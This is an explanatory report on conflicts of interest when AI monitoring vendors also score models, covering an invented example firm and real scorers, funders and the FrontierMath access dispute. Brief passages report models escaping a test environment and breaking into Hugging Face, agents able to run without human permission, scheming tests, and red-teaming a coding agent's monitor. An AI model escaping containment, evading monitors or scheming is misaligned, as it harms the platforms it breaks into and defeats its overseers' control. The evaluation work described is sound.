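# Conflicts of interest when AI monitoring vendors also score the models they monitor

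## What is an alignment dashboard, and when does the firm behind it have a conflict of interest?

An alignment dashboard is a regularly updated display of measures meant to show whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves as its developer or user intends. The developer is the company that trains the model and offers it for use. Many dashboards come from tool vendors, which sell software for testing, monitoring or filtering models. Some vendors also run scoring platforms, which publish or sell grades and rankings of AI models. A vendor that does both may grade a company that pays it, or one whose customers it hopes to sell to.

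In an invented example, a firm called Tarnbrook sells a monitor, software that watches a model in use and flags harmful or unauthorised behaviour, to a developer called Ostrey. Tarnbrook also sells a filter, which blocks harmful requests and answers, to banks and hospitals that build products on Ostrey's model. It publishes a free safety ranking of twenty models, including Ostrey's.

### How model output becomes a number

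Ostrey's engineers would probably see a screen much like those in products already on sale. *Monitoring Dashboard*, documentation from the small vendor AIGuard, shows a sample display with 8.4% of answers flagged as hallucinations (made-up content), an "attack vulnerability" of 2.1%, response times, and 14 cases awaiting human review. The dashboard in Grafana's *GenAI evaluations* covers hallucination, toxicity and bias. Future AGI, another vendor, advises putting three measures on the main panel and more than 57 others one click away. *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)*, a 2025 proposal, would add a chart of how a model's alignment score drifts from version to version.

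Tarnbrook cannot watch the traffic of developers that are not its clients, so it bases its public ranking on tests. Its staff send each model 1,000 requests for help with something harmful and count the refusals. They try 500 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to talk a model out of its restrictions. They also set up 200 scenarios in which the model could finish a job faster by lying about what it did. The tests need more than one run because the same input can produce different outputs by chance, as Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI, explains in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*

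The next step is to label every answer as acceptable or not. Vendors often use an LLM judge for this, a language model that grades another model's output. For its judge, Grafana's product uses models from OpenAI or Anthropic, two developers whose models appear in public rankings.

Suppose the labels show that Ostrey's model refused 96% of the harmful requests, resisted 60% of the jailbreaks and behaved honestly in 90% of the deception scenarios. A plain average gives a grade of 82. If Tarnbrook thinks jailbreaks matter most and gives them half the weight and the other two categories a quarter each, the same answers produce a grade of 76.5.

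Researchers face the same kind of choice. *Are Aligned Large Language Models Still Misaligned?* (2026) proposes an "Alignment Score" built from coverage, which reflects how much real misalignment the checks catch, and the false failure rate, which reflects how often they fail a sound answer. The score is the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate, so it sits closer to the lower of those two values than an ordinary average would. With 90% coverage and 40% false failures, the score is 72%, compared with 75% for an ordinary average.

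Neither "alignment" nor "alignment dashboard" has a settled meaning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment as the effort to make AI systems "behave in line with human intentions and values". In Databricks' *How to monitor AI assistant alignment with company policies over time*, an aligned assistant follows its company's current policies. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) is about how well a real system fits the mathematical model that engineers use to prove things about it. The closest match to the full phrase is an unsigned documentation page, *Intent Alignment Dashboards*, which describes a screen that compares live figures with thresholds declared in advance, such as a fairness ratio of at least 0.90. A model could meet all of those thresholds and still deceive its users if nobody had declared a threshold for deception.

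### Tests, monitors, ratings, audits and certificates

Evaluation is the broadest term in use. Brundage and colleagues apply it to any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. An external evaluation gives what the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls a "snapshot", whereas monitoring continues after release. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) defines monitoring as supervising a model and preventing unintended actions without feeding the results back into the model. So Tarnbrook is evaluating when it sends Ostrey's model 1,000 harmful requests, and monitoring when its software flags a live conversation.

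The two can give different results without either being wrong. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that operational figures such as clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a product meets the goals of the company that deployed it, but not whether it helps users check what it tells them. Benchmark tests of the model alone do not show this either.

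Raters turn evidence into grades, but they don't have to collect the evidence themselves. Buck (his LessWrong username), a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, separates generating facts from analysing them. He is unsure whether any one organisation should do both, because the skills seem so different. He also says raters have to decide how to treat a developer that discloses very little. The rating site AI Lab Watch at first gave Google a low security score because it disclosed so little, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made them find the ratings less credible.

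An audit is more formal. A qualified party examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims, and gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Certification adds a formal statement to that effect. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it is based on, and to become invalid when those change. A certificate can also cover less than a buyer assumes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites the international standard ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. A management system is a company's set of procedures, so a certificate for it doesn't measure what the model does. Tarnbrook's ranking is a rating based on its own evaluations,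 not an audit or a certificate, even if the badge looks official.

The other distinction concerns who does the grading. A developer that tests its own model is a first party, a customer that tests a model it uses is a second party, and a third party is neither. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, then head of Humane Intelligence, objected to first-party grading because "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Third-party grading is the usual remedy, but Tarnbrook counts as a third party whatever it sells to Ostrey, because the term means only that it is neither the developer nor a customer using the model. Brundage and colleagues at one point equate third-party statements with statements free of conflicts of interest, although they later explain at length why auditors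 need safeguards against such conflicts.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

A widely quoted definition comes from a 2009 National Academies report, in which a committee of the Institute of Medicine called a conflict of interest "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the judgment, such as the welfare of patients in medicine or an accurate grade in Tarnbrook's case. Besides money, secondary interests include professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, family, students and colleagues, according to the passage of the report quoted in Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest*.

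A grader should be independent both in fact and in appearance. It is independent in fact if it judges without influence, and in appearance if it has no ties that would make a reasonable outsider doubt that. USAID (2024), the US foreign aid agency, required both in a disclosure form for its evaluators, who had to be impartial and "viewed as impartial by third parties". The second requirement is useful because outsiders can check contracts and shareholdings but cannot directly observe whether a grader is impartial.

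Accountants apply a similar test. In a guide, the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC, 2022) tells them to ask what a "reasonable and informed third party" would conclude, and lists five kinds of threat to a professional's duties: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. Tarnbrook faces at least three: self-interest, because it earns money from Ostrey; self-review, because any grade for Ostrey's monitored model is partly a grade for Tarnbrook's own monitor; and intimidation, because Ostrey can threaten to take its business elsewhere.

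Kalkar and colleagues say that independent evaluators may hold views about AI so long as those views do not settle the finding in advance. The standard for commercial ties is stricter. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which covers outside evaluators who work inside a developer, sets a minimum of full editorial control, disclosed conflicts, no significant commercial ties to the developer and no payment that depends on the outcome. Tarnbrook could have full editorial control over its ranking and still fail the requirement on commercial ties.

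### Which way Tarnbrook's interests pull

People who worry about paid graders usually worry about leniency. Tarnbrook has reasons for leniency, and it has reasons for severity as well.

| Tarnbrook's interest | Grade it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing the monitor contract | High for Ostrey | An annoyed client can leave |
| Testing Ostrey's new models early | High for Ostrey | Ostrey decides who gets access |
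| Selling filters to Ostrey's customers | Low for Ostrey's unprotected model | A worried bank buys protection |
| Selling filters to other developers' customers | Low for those developers | There is no contract to lose |
| Keeping readers' trust | Accurate for everyone | A ranking caught in error loses its readers |

Suppose Ostrey pays $3 million a year for the monitor, and Ostrey's customers spend $4 million a year on filters. Tarnbrook expects a poor grade for Ostrey to raise those filter sales by a quarter, or $1 million. If the poor grade also carries a one-in-two chance of losing the monitor contract, the expected loss is $1.5 million, and Tarnbrook does better by grading leniently. At a one-in-five chance, the expected loss is only $600,000, so a harsh grade is more profitable. The gain and the expected loss are equal at one in three. An outsider with copies of all Tarnbrook's contracts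 still could not tell which way the firm leans, because that depends on Tarnbrook's private estimate of how likely Ostrey is to cancel over a poor grade.

Tarnbrook's incentives are simpler when it grades a rival developer that buys nothing from it. Tarnbrook risks no contract by giving a low grade, and the grade may help it sell filters to the rival's customers. The rival may also buy the monitor in response. In a ranking, where one model's place depends on the others, grading clients leniently and grading everyone else harshly both help the clients' models rank higher.

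The last row of the table gives the main defence of vendors who publish scores. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors have a strong reason to be right because their reputations rest almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their assessments. This argument is strongest for a firm that only does assessments. It is weaker for Tarnbrook, which could keep selling filters for years even if its ranking lost some credibility.

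### Four ties between a grader and a developer

The most obvious tie is payment for the grade itself, as in a developer-pays arrangement, where the company whose model is tested pays the grader. Kalkar and colleagues expect graders to be lenient where companies can shop around, because a flattering result wins repeat business. A fixed fee helps, but Brundage and colleagues consider it insufficient, since a grader may still believe that future work depends on a good result. Tarnbrook avoids this tie as long as its ranking is free, but would have it if it charged Ostrey for a detailed report or for the right to print the grade in advertisements.

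The grader or its staff may own shares in the developer, or the developer may own shares in the grader. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit, and would require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They do not propose a general ban because so many specialists own such shares that a ban might leave too few auditors. Former employees of a private company may also find it hard to sell their shares quickly. Kalkar and colleagues favour recusal for anyone with direct equity, and extend the rule to immediate family.

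Tarnbrook's strongest tie is the sale of other services. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government recognises to check AI systems, from selling remediation or advice to the companies they evaluate. That rule would probably cover the monitor contract. As worded, it would not cover the filters, because Ostrey's customers buy them, so Tarnbrook would still have an incentive to grade harshly. Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid heavy dependence on one client, and note that other fields have set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, though they concede that those limits may be hard to meet in a field with so few large developers. If Tarnbrook's total income is $12 million, Ostrey supplies 25% of it.

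A grader that takes no money from developers can still have a conflict of interest if it depends on them for access. Developers decide who may test their models and in what form, and researchers who probe too hard risk losing that access, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recounts. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its partly free use of computing power encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies", although it says it takes no other payment from them. Tarnbrook wants to publish a grade on the day a new model comes out, so it needs Ostrey's permission to test the model beforehand.

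These four are not the only possibilities. Evaluators and developers' staff often know each other, and Kalkar and colleagues are as concerned about shared ideas as they are about these social ties. Published schemes also use different categories. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's categories for auditors, which are financial, employment and business relationships. *Audit Cards* (2025), a template for reporting on AI evaluations, asks for disclosure of conflicts of interest, compensation and level of access, among other things.

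### Why a conflict does not prove bias

The Association of Health Care Journalists' glossary entry *Conflict of interest* states that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone. So a grader with a conflict has an incentive that could bias the grade, but the grade may still be accurate.

Suppose Tarnbrook gives Ostrey's model a score of 82 and gives 64 to the model of a rival that has no contract with Tarnbrook. Favouritism could explain the gap, but so could a monitor that works, if Tarnbrook tested Ostrey's model with the monitor switched on. Ostrey's model may also have been safer before Tarnbrook arrived, if careful developers are the ones that buy monitors. The two published scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Another grader with no stake in either company could help by running the same prompts on both models, with the monitor off and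 the models' names hidden from whoever labels the answers. If the gap stayed at 18 points, favouritism in the labelling would look unlikely, though the choice of prompts might still favour Ostrey.

A grader with no commercial ties can still get a score wrong. It can choose poor tests, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that bias can shape what experts notice and which evidence they pursue without any conscious intent. Readers also cannot correct for Tarnbrook's conflict by subtracting a few points from Ostrey's 82, because the filter business may already have pushed the grade down.

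## Who owns the platforms that score AI models, and who pays them?

Tarnbrook is invented, but several real companies combine the same lines of business. The table lists the main scorers active in 2026. Some publish rankings, while others mostly publish assessments of particular models or developers. The last row covers developers that publish test results for their own models.

| Scorer | Owner or main backers | What it scores | What else it sells or offers | Who pays | What it discloses |
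|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Investors, including Andreessen Horowitz | Users' preferences between two answers | Private evaluations | Developers, investors | Ranking rules, some voting data |
| Artificial Analysis | Founders and early investors | Capability, speed, price | Subscriptions, private tests | Businesses, developers | Test methods |
| Vals AI | Investors, led by Andreessen Horowitz | Professional work such as law and finance | Custom benchmarks | Customers, investors | Investors, valuation, growth |
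| Design Arena | Start-up from the Y Combinator programme | Users' preferences between AI-made designs | Unclear | Investors; other income unclear | Voting method |
| Scale AI | Meta holds 49% | Capability and safety | Training data, evaluations | Developers, businesses, governments | Test methods, few of the questions |
| Cisco | Public shareholders | Resistance to attacks | Filters, monitors, network equipment | Business customers | Test methods |
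| Giskard | Private company | Safety and reliability | Testing software | Business customers, research grants | Research partners, sample questions |
| Vectara | Private company | Made-up content in summaries | Tools for building AI assistants | Business customers | Scores, choice of judge |
| Gray Swan | Founders and investors | Resistance to attacks | Filters, attack testing | Developers, businesses | Contest results |
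| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Deception and related behaviour | Watcher, a monitor | Clients, at market rates | Summary of conflict rules |
| METR | Nonprofit | Abilities and risks of AI agents | Free evaluation software | Donors, a small EU contract | Donors, free model use, conflict policy |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Model behaviour, incidents | Docent, an analysis tool | Mainly donors | Independence policy |
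| OpenAI, Anthropic | Their own shareholders | Their own models | The models themselves | The developers | Results they choose to publish |

### Rankings that investors paid to build

Arena began as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site uses these votes to rank the models. The researchers formed a company in 2025 and raised $100 million that May, and in January 2026 they announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Arena sells evaluations to developers, so its customers include companies it ranks. Some of these customers also use the site to test models before release.

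Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an index of capability, which it publishes alongside each model's price and speed. It sells subscriptions to businesses and private tests to developers. Two of its early investors, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, joined Meta's AI division in 2025, and Meta's models appear in the index. Design Arena, a younger start-up, works much like Arena, except that people vote on websites and images.

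Vals AI, which builds tests from the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors, has published more about its finances than most platforms that score AI models. In *Series A*, its chief executive, Krishnan (2026), announced in August 2026 that the company had raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. An earlier round in 2024 raised $5 million, according to *Vals AI*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. CNBC (2026) reported that the company's staff grew from eight to about 30 during 2026.

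Krishnan says revenue has grown to eight times the total for 2025 and the number of customers has doubled. He doesn't say how much of that revenue comes from developers, which readers would need to know to judge the conflict. He says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have cited Vals results in the documents they publish with their models. A developer that quotes a score in its publicity benefits from a good one, whether or not it paid for the test.

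Vals released one of its new products, an "RSI Index", with CoreWeave. RSI usually stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help build better AI systems. CoreWeave rents computing power to AI developers, including OpenAI and Meta. It may have contributed only computers to the index, but it benefits when its customers do well, and a test of dangerous capabilities could slow them down.

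*Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a post by four people at a16z, which invested in Vals, compares the company to the credit rating firms Moody's and S&P, to financial auditors and to UL, which certifies product safety. It argues that buyers need a trusted outsider to do the measuring because sellers know more than buyers and want to look good. That is a good reason to have a company like Vals, but it doesn't settle who should pay for it. Companies that issue bonds pay for most Moody's and S&P ratings.

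Li and colleagues also praise Vals for keeping its test questions private and limiting how often anyone can run them. This makes it harder for developers to train models on the answers. But readers can't inspect private questions, so they have to trust the firm more.

Investors in scoring companies may also own stakes in AI developers. Besides Vals, a16z has invested in Arena and in Promptfoo, a maker of testing tools that OpenAI agreed to buy in 2026, as Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) notes. The firm has also invested in developers, including Mistral and xAI. Suppose a fund owns 10% of a scoring company worth $400 million and 1% of a developer worth $20 billion, so its stakes are worth $40 million and $200 million. If a flattering score raises the developer's value by 1%, the fund gains $2 million. It loses money overall only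 if the score also lowers the scoring company's value by more than 5%. This gives the fund a motive to seek flattering scores, but it would still have to persuade the people who run the tests, and there is no sign that a16z has tried.

Scale AI sells training data and evaluations to AI companies and publishes leaderboards that include models from Meta, its largest outside shareholder. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company in non-voting shares, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Google and OpenAI then cut back their business with Scale, according to press reports at the time. They were probably worried more about Meta learning their plans from the data they ordered than about the leaderboards. Still, their reaction suggests how quickly a developer's rivals can lose trust in a supplier once that developer owns part of it.

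### Vendors that rank models and sell protection for them

Most of the rankings above measure capability or taste. The firms most similar to Tarnbrook score safety or reliability and also sell a product that improves it.

Vectara's leaderboard shows how often a model adds unsupported statements when it summarises a document. Vectara grades the summaries with a detection model it built and sells tools that help businesses reduce these errors. Giskard, a French company, sells software that searches AI products for weaknesses and runs a benchmark called Phare. Giskard names Google DeepMind as a research partner on Phare, which also scores Google's models.

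Cisco publishes a security leaderboard and sells AI Defense, a product that filters attacks on models. In 2024 it also announced investments in two model developers, Cohere and Mistral, and in Scale AI. As a seller of filters, Cisco has the same reason as Tarnbrook to score models harshly, but its investments give it a reason to go easier on Cohere and Mistral. The money at stake is small compared with Cisco's sales of network equipment, whereas the related product is most of the business for Vectara or Giskard.

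Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to make models break their rules, and sells filters and attack testing. It raised $40 million in 2026, according to Funding Intelligence, a start-up deal tracker that did not identify the investors. Gray Swan's tie to OpenAI is better documented. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor and a co-founder of Gray Swan, leads the OpenAI committee that can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*.

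The effect of Kolter holding posts at both Gray Swan and OpenAI is hard to predict. It could make Gray Swan more lenient with OpenAI's models, or OpenAI more willing to buy from Gray Swan. It could also make Kolter more demanding on the committee, because he has seen how often attacks succeed. Much of the same expertise qualifies him for both posts, and few people have it. Lists of shareholders and contracts would not reveal the connection. The recusal rule that Kalkar and colleagues propose applies to people who own shares in the developer, so it would not clearly cover someone who holds a senior oversight role there.

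### Apollo Research becomes a vendor

Apollo Research became known for testing models for scheming, in which a model hides its aims or actions from the people overseeing it. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It cited growing demand for its research and evaluations, and said it was setting up "a separate product team" that would start with monitoring AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software.

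Apollo Research now sells a monitor called Watcher. *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a free version and a paid one for large organisations. Watcher works with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and blocks actions such as deleting a company's code. Apollo's own figures for the product are 93% recall for the most serious failures and a false positive rate below 1% on harmless actions.

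Apollo has published little about how it keeps the two activities apart. It has the separate team, and the January announcement also mentioned new governance mechanisms to protect the mission. But Apollo's staff page lists its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, under "Monitoring & Product", so he has a direct role in the product despite any separation below him.

Its conflict rules are older than the announcement. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lists four:

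- It refuses work where the pay depends on the result.
- It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation under test.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its findings.

The same document argues that organisations should pay the evaluators who work for them a fair market price, at least until the field finds a better system. None of the four rules covers cases where Apollo's own product competes with what it is testing.

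Such a case arose in September 2026, when Apollo tested Codex auto-review, an OpenAI feature that checks what Codex does, by trying to get harmful actions past it. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* mentions this pilot, and an earlier one with Anthropic, on the page that presents Watcher. Any weakness Apollo finds in OpenAI's built-in check is useful to OpenAI, but it also gives Codex customers a reason to install Watcher. Apollo says it is helping OpenAI fix the weaknesses, which works against that sales interest. People who build monitors are also likely to be good at breaking them.

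### What happened when larger companies bought the testers

Many companies use evaluation software to produce their own scores instead of relying on published rankings. In July 2026 LayerLens, which sells such software, complained that the independent makers were disappearing. LayerLens' *The Company That Builds the Agent Should Not Grade Its Homework* (2026) describes four of the six major vendors as now "captive" to larger platforms, but it names only two purchases and later counts four vendors as still independent. LayerLens would gain customers if buyers came to distrust its competitors, so the companies' own announcements are better evidence of ownership.

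On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software attacks AI applications to find their weak points. OpenAI said that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, used Promptfoo. The deal still had to meet the usual closing conditions when it was announced, but LayerLens was treating it as complete by July.

OpenAI said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that create and run AI agents. It also promised to continue the open-source version, but made no specific promise about rival models. According to Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, Promptfoo still works with models from Anthropic, Google, Mistral, Cohere and others. LayerLens describes the tool as built around OpenAI's models first, but doesn't name any rival that has lost support.

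So the coverage seems to have survived so far. If OpenAI dropped a competitor from the open-source version, users could restore it in their own copy. It is harder to tell whether the coverage is equally good for everyone, because support for a rival's model means only that the software can send it a test. OpenAI will now have the main say in which attacks Promptfoo's staff add and how soon, so it could favour its own models even if the software still connected to every rival's.

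Sacra expects the damage to show up in purchasing decisions, because a company that uses models from several developers may prefer a tool that none of them owns. It gives Protect AI, SPLX and Noma Security as examples of neutral alternatives. Palo Alto Networks had already bought Protect AI, and Zscaler had already bought SPLX, both in 2025. The buyers are security companies that don't compete with the big model developers, but they sell protection, so their interests resemble Cisco's more than OpenAI's.

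Cisco bought Galileo, which makes software for evaluating and monitoring agents and has also published its own ranking of models. Cisco announced in April 2026 that it intended to buy the company. Lin, writing for Splunk, a Cisco subsidiary, later confirmed in *Splunk Observability + Galileo* that the deal was complete. Splunk says the product is now called Splunk Agent Observability.

Lin describes how Galileo's evaluations and filters will fit into Splunk's monitoring service but doesn't discuss which developers' models they cover. Cisco has less reason than OpenAI to exclude any developer's models, since it wants to sell monitoring to customers of every developer. Galileo also grades answers with Luna-2, its own family of small models, which reduces its need to use a developer's model as the judge. But the same product now scores an agent and blocks its bad outputs, and it belongs to a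 company that ranks the underlying models.

### Nonprofits, donors and free access

METR has received more money than most nonprofit evaluators, and its income has risen quickly. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organiser TED, raised about $38 million for a joint project between METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). CNBC, citing METR's tax filing, puts its total contributions for 2024 at $13.6 million. CNBC also reports that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

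The $71 million that donors have committed is more than five times what METR took in during 2024, but they may pay it over several years. If they paid it over three, METR would get just under $24 million a year, about 1.7 times the 2024 figure. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, while the companies it assesses have raised tens of billions of dollars.

METR says AI companies give it free use of their models but no money. Its funding page lists foundations, individual donors, the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI asked for an outside review, and two METR employees and a contractor worked on it. METR told CNBC that it accepted no payment from OpenAI for the work.

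METR's rules on donations appear to have become stricter. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an undated online post, METR's founder Barnes said the organisation was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of METR's funding. She listed this as an example of a conflicting incentive. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

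A ban on employees does not cover shareholders. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for its recommendations, and that fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Tallinn has also warned about the dangers of AI for years, so there is little reason to assume he wants lenient assessments. But METR's funding is not completely separate from the wealth of the companies it studies, and complete separation may not be achievable because many of the people worried about AI also hold AI shares.

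Critics think the problem goes well beyond money. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a writer connected with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation organisations claim an independence from AI companies that they don't have. METR does depend on the companies for access. For its 2026 risk report, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it could not have done without their agreement (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). METR still concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without human knowledge or permission, although they could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation. One critical report does not prove independence, but it is evidence against the idea that companies always get a favourable result in return for access.

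Transluce, another nonprofit, investigates incidents and tests how models behave. It also offers Docent, a tool for analysing what AI agents have done, which its website lists under "Products". According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the network that wrote AEF-1, a December 2025 standard on the minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. As a nonprofit, Transluce faces no pressure from shareholders, but because it is an evaluator itself, it still has an interest in a standard that it can meet.

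Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that refusing payment doesn't remove an auditor's conflict of interest. An auditor who publishes something unfavourable also has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" That question is most pressing for a company that needs paying clients. Anthropic has said it will directly fund the evaluators that the consulting firm Accenture is placing inside it. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

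### Developers that score themselves and each other

Developers pay for a lot of testing themselves. OpenAI has a web page of safety results for its models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publish long reports when they release a new model. Rumman Chowdhury objected to this first-party grading, though the conflict of interest is easy to see because OpenAI's page is clearly not an outside opinion.

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, each using its own tests for problems such as flattery, self-preservation and help with misuse, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Neither company was acting as the other's customer. As competitors, both had a reason to be harsh, but they also had a reason to be polite, because both knew they were about to publish results on each other's models.

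Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned as its own models or better, but found "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, mostly around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following instructions in the right order of priority but weaker at resisting jailbreaks. Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards to make the tests possible, so the tested systems differed slightly from what customers were using. By the time the results were published, both companies had released newer models, and each said its own had improved.

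## How can a commercial interest change a ranking without false data?

Before a platform publishes a ranking, it decides which tests to run, which questions to ask, who may see them in advance, how many versions of a model a developer may try, which results to publish, how to weight them and when to test again. Most of these decisions have several defensible options. A platform that wants to please a client can choose the options that favor that client without publishing any false numbers.

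### Which tests, and whose questions

Two alignment rankings from 2026 show how widely the choice of behaviours to score can vary. Arena's Alignment Index for AI agents, launched in October, covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a study with its own public leaderboard, tests 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours in six categories. A model that manipulates users would lose points on the study's leaderboard, but on Arena's index it would lose them only if the manipulation also involved one of the three listed failures.

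Tarnbrook could use this freedom to sell more filters by filling its ranking mostly with jailbreak tests. How far this could distort the ranking depends on how closely different tests agree. *Pressure Reveals Character* reports a "general alignment factor": models that do well on some behaviours tend to do well on others. If that holds widely, the choice of tests can't easily make a bad model rank well, but it can still reorder models with similar overall scores.

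Visitors write the questions for Arena's main leaderboard, but the mix of questions still affects the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites a set of 33,000 released conversations that includes dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mention Chaucer. The site also capped prompts at 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian would tend to rise in the ranking even if nobody changed it.

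Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks. They began the work after noticing that one of their models seemed to appear less often than competitors' models. They disclose this, and much of their evidence comes from data that others can check, but they still had an interest in the answer.

### When the ranker also sells training data

Other platforms write private questions and pay experts to judge the answers. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, call these firms private data curators and note that some also sell training data to the developers they rank. Their main example is Scale AI. Selling training data can undo the advantage of private questions, because a curator may sell a developer practice questions that resemble the ones in its ranking. The curator may also use the same experts to write the training answers and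 judge the tests. A model trained on those experts' answers will tend to answer in the way they like, so it can score well even if everyone at the curator is honest.

Bansal and Maini simulated this with two invented companies. GPT-4o played the experts at one company and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played those at the other, and each answered 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers, then had GPT-4o and Claude each compare the two copies on 805 new questions. The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers won 50.7% of comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge and 39.1% when Claude was. Changing the judge moved each copy's rating by 44 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess.

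The experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is. It used language models in place of human experts, and each copy learned from only one company's data, whereas a large developer can buy data from several. There was also no neutral judge, so nobody knows which of the two results was closer to the truth. Maini himself had a commercial connection to DatologyAI, a start-up that prepares training data.

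Bansal and Maini suggest two remedies from finance: barriers between a firm's divisions and a "Financial Incentive Statement" in which the evaluator declares its ties. A barrier would stop sales staff from asking the scoring team for favours, but it wouldn't help if both divisions hired the same experts.

### FrontierMath and who sees the questions beforehand

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a test made up of new, unpublished mathematics problems so that no model could have been trained on them. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The public learned only after that announcement that OpenAI had paid for the test.

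Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed the terms in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could read the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any developer's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study most of the test, and its competitors needed its consent to do the same.

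More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. Most contractors believed that Epoch would keep the questions fully private and that nobody else would run the test, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an online post by one of them. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. The contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI in public, but Epoch later acknowledged that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying.

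Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Access can help a developer even if it keeps such a promise. The contractor had heard second-hand that OpenAI used the problems for validation, which means checking a model's performance during development. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model with the same general ability and releases the one that does best on FrontierMath. The developer hasn't trained on the problems, but the released model's score is the highest of ten. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this with o3. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's figure was accurate, but that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the held-back problems.

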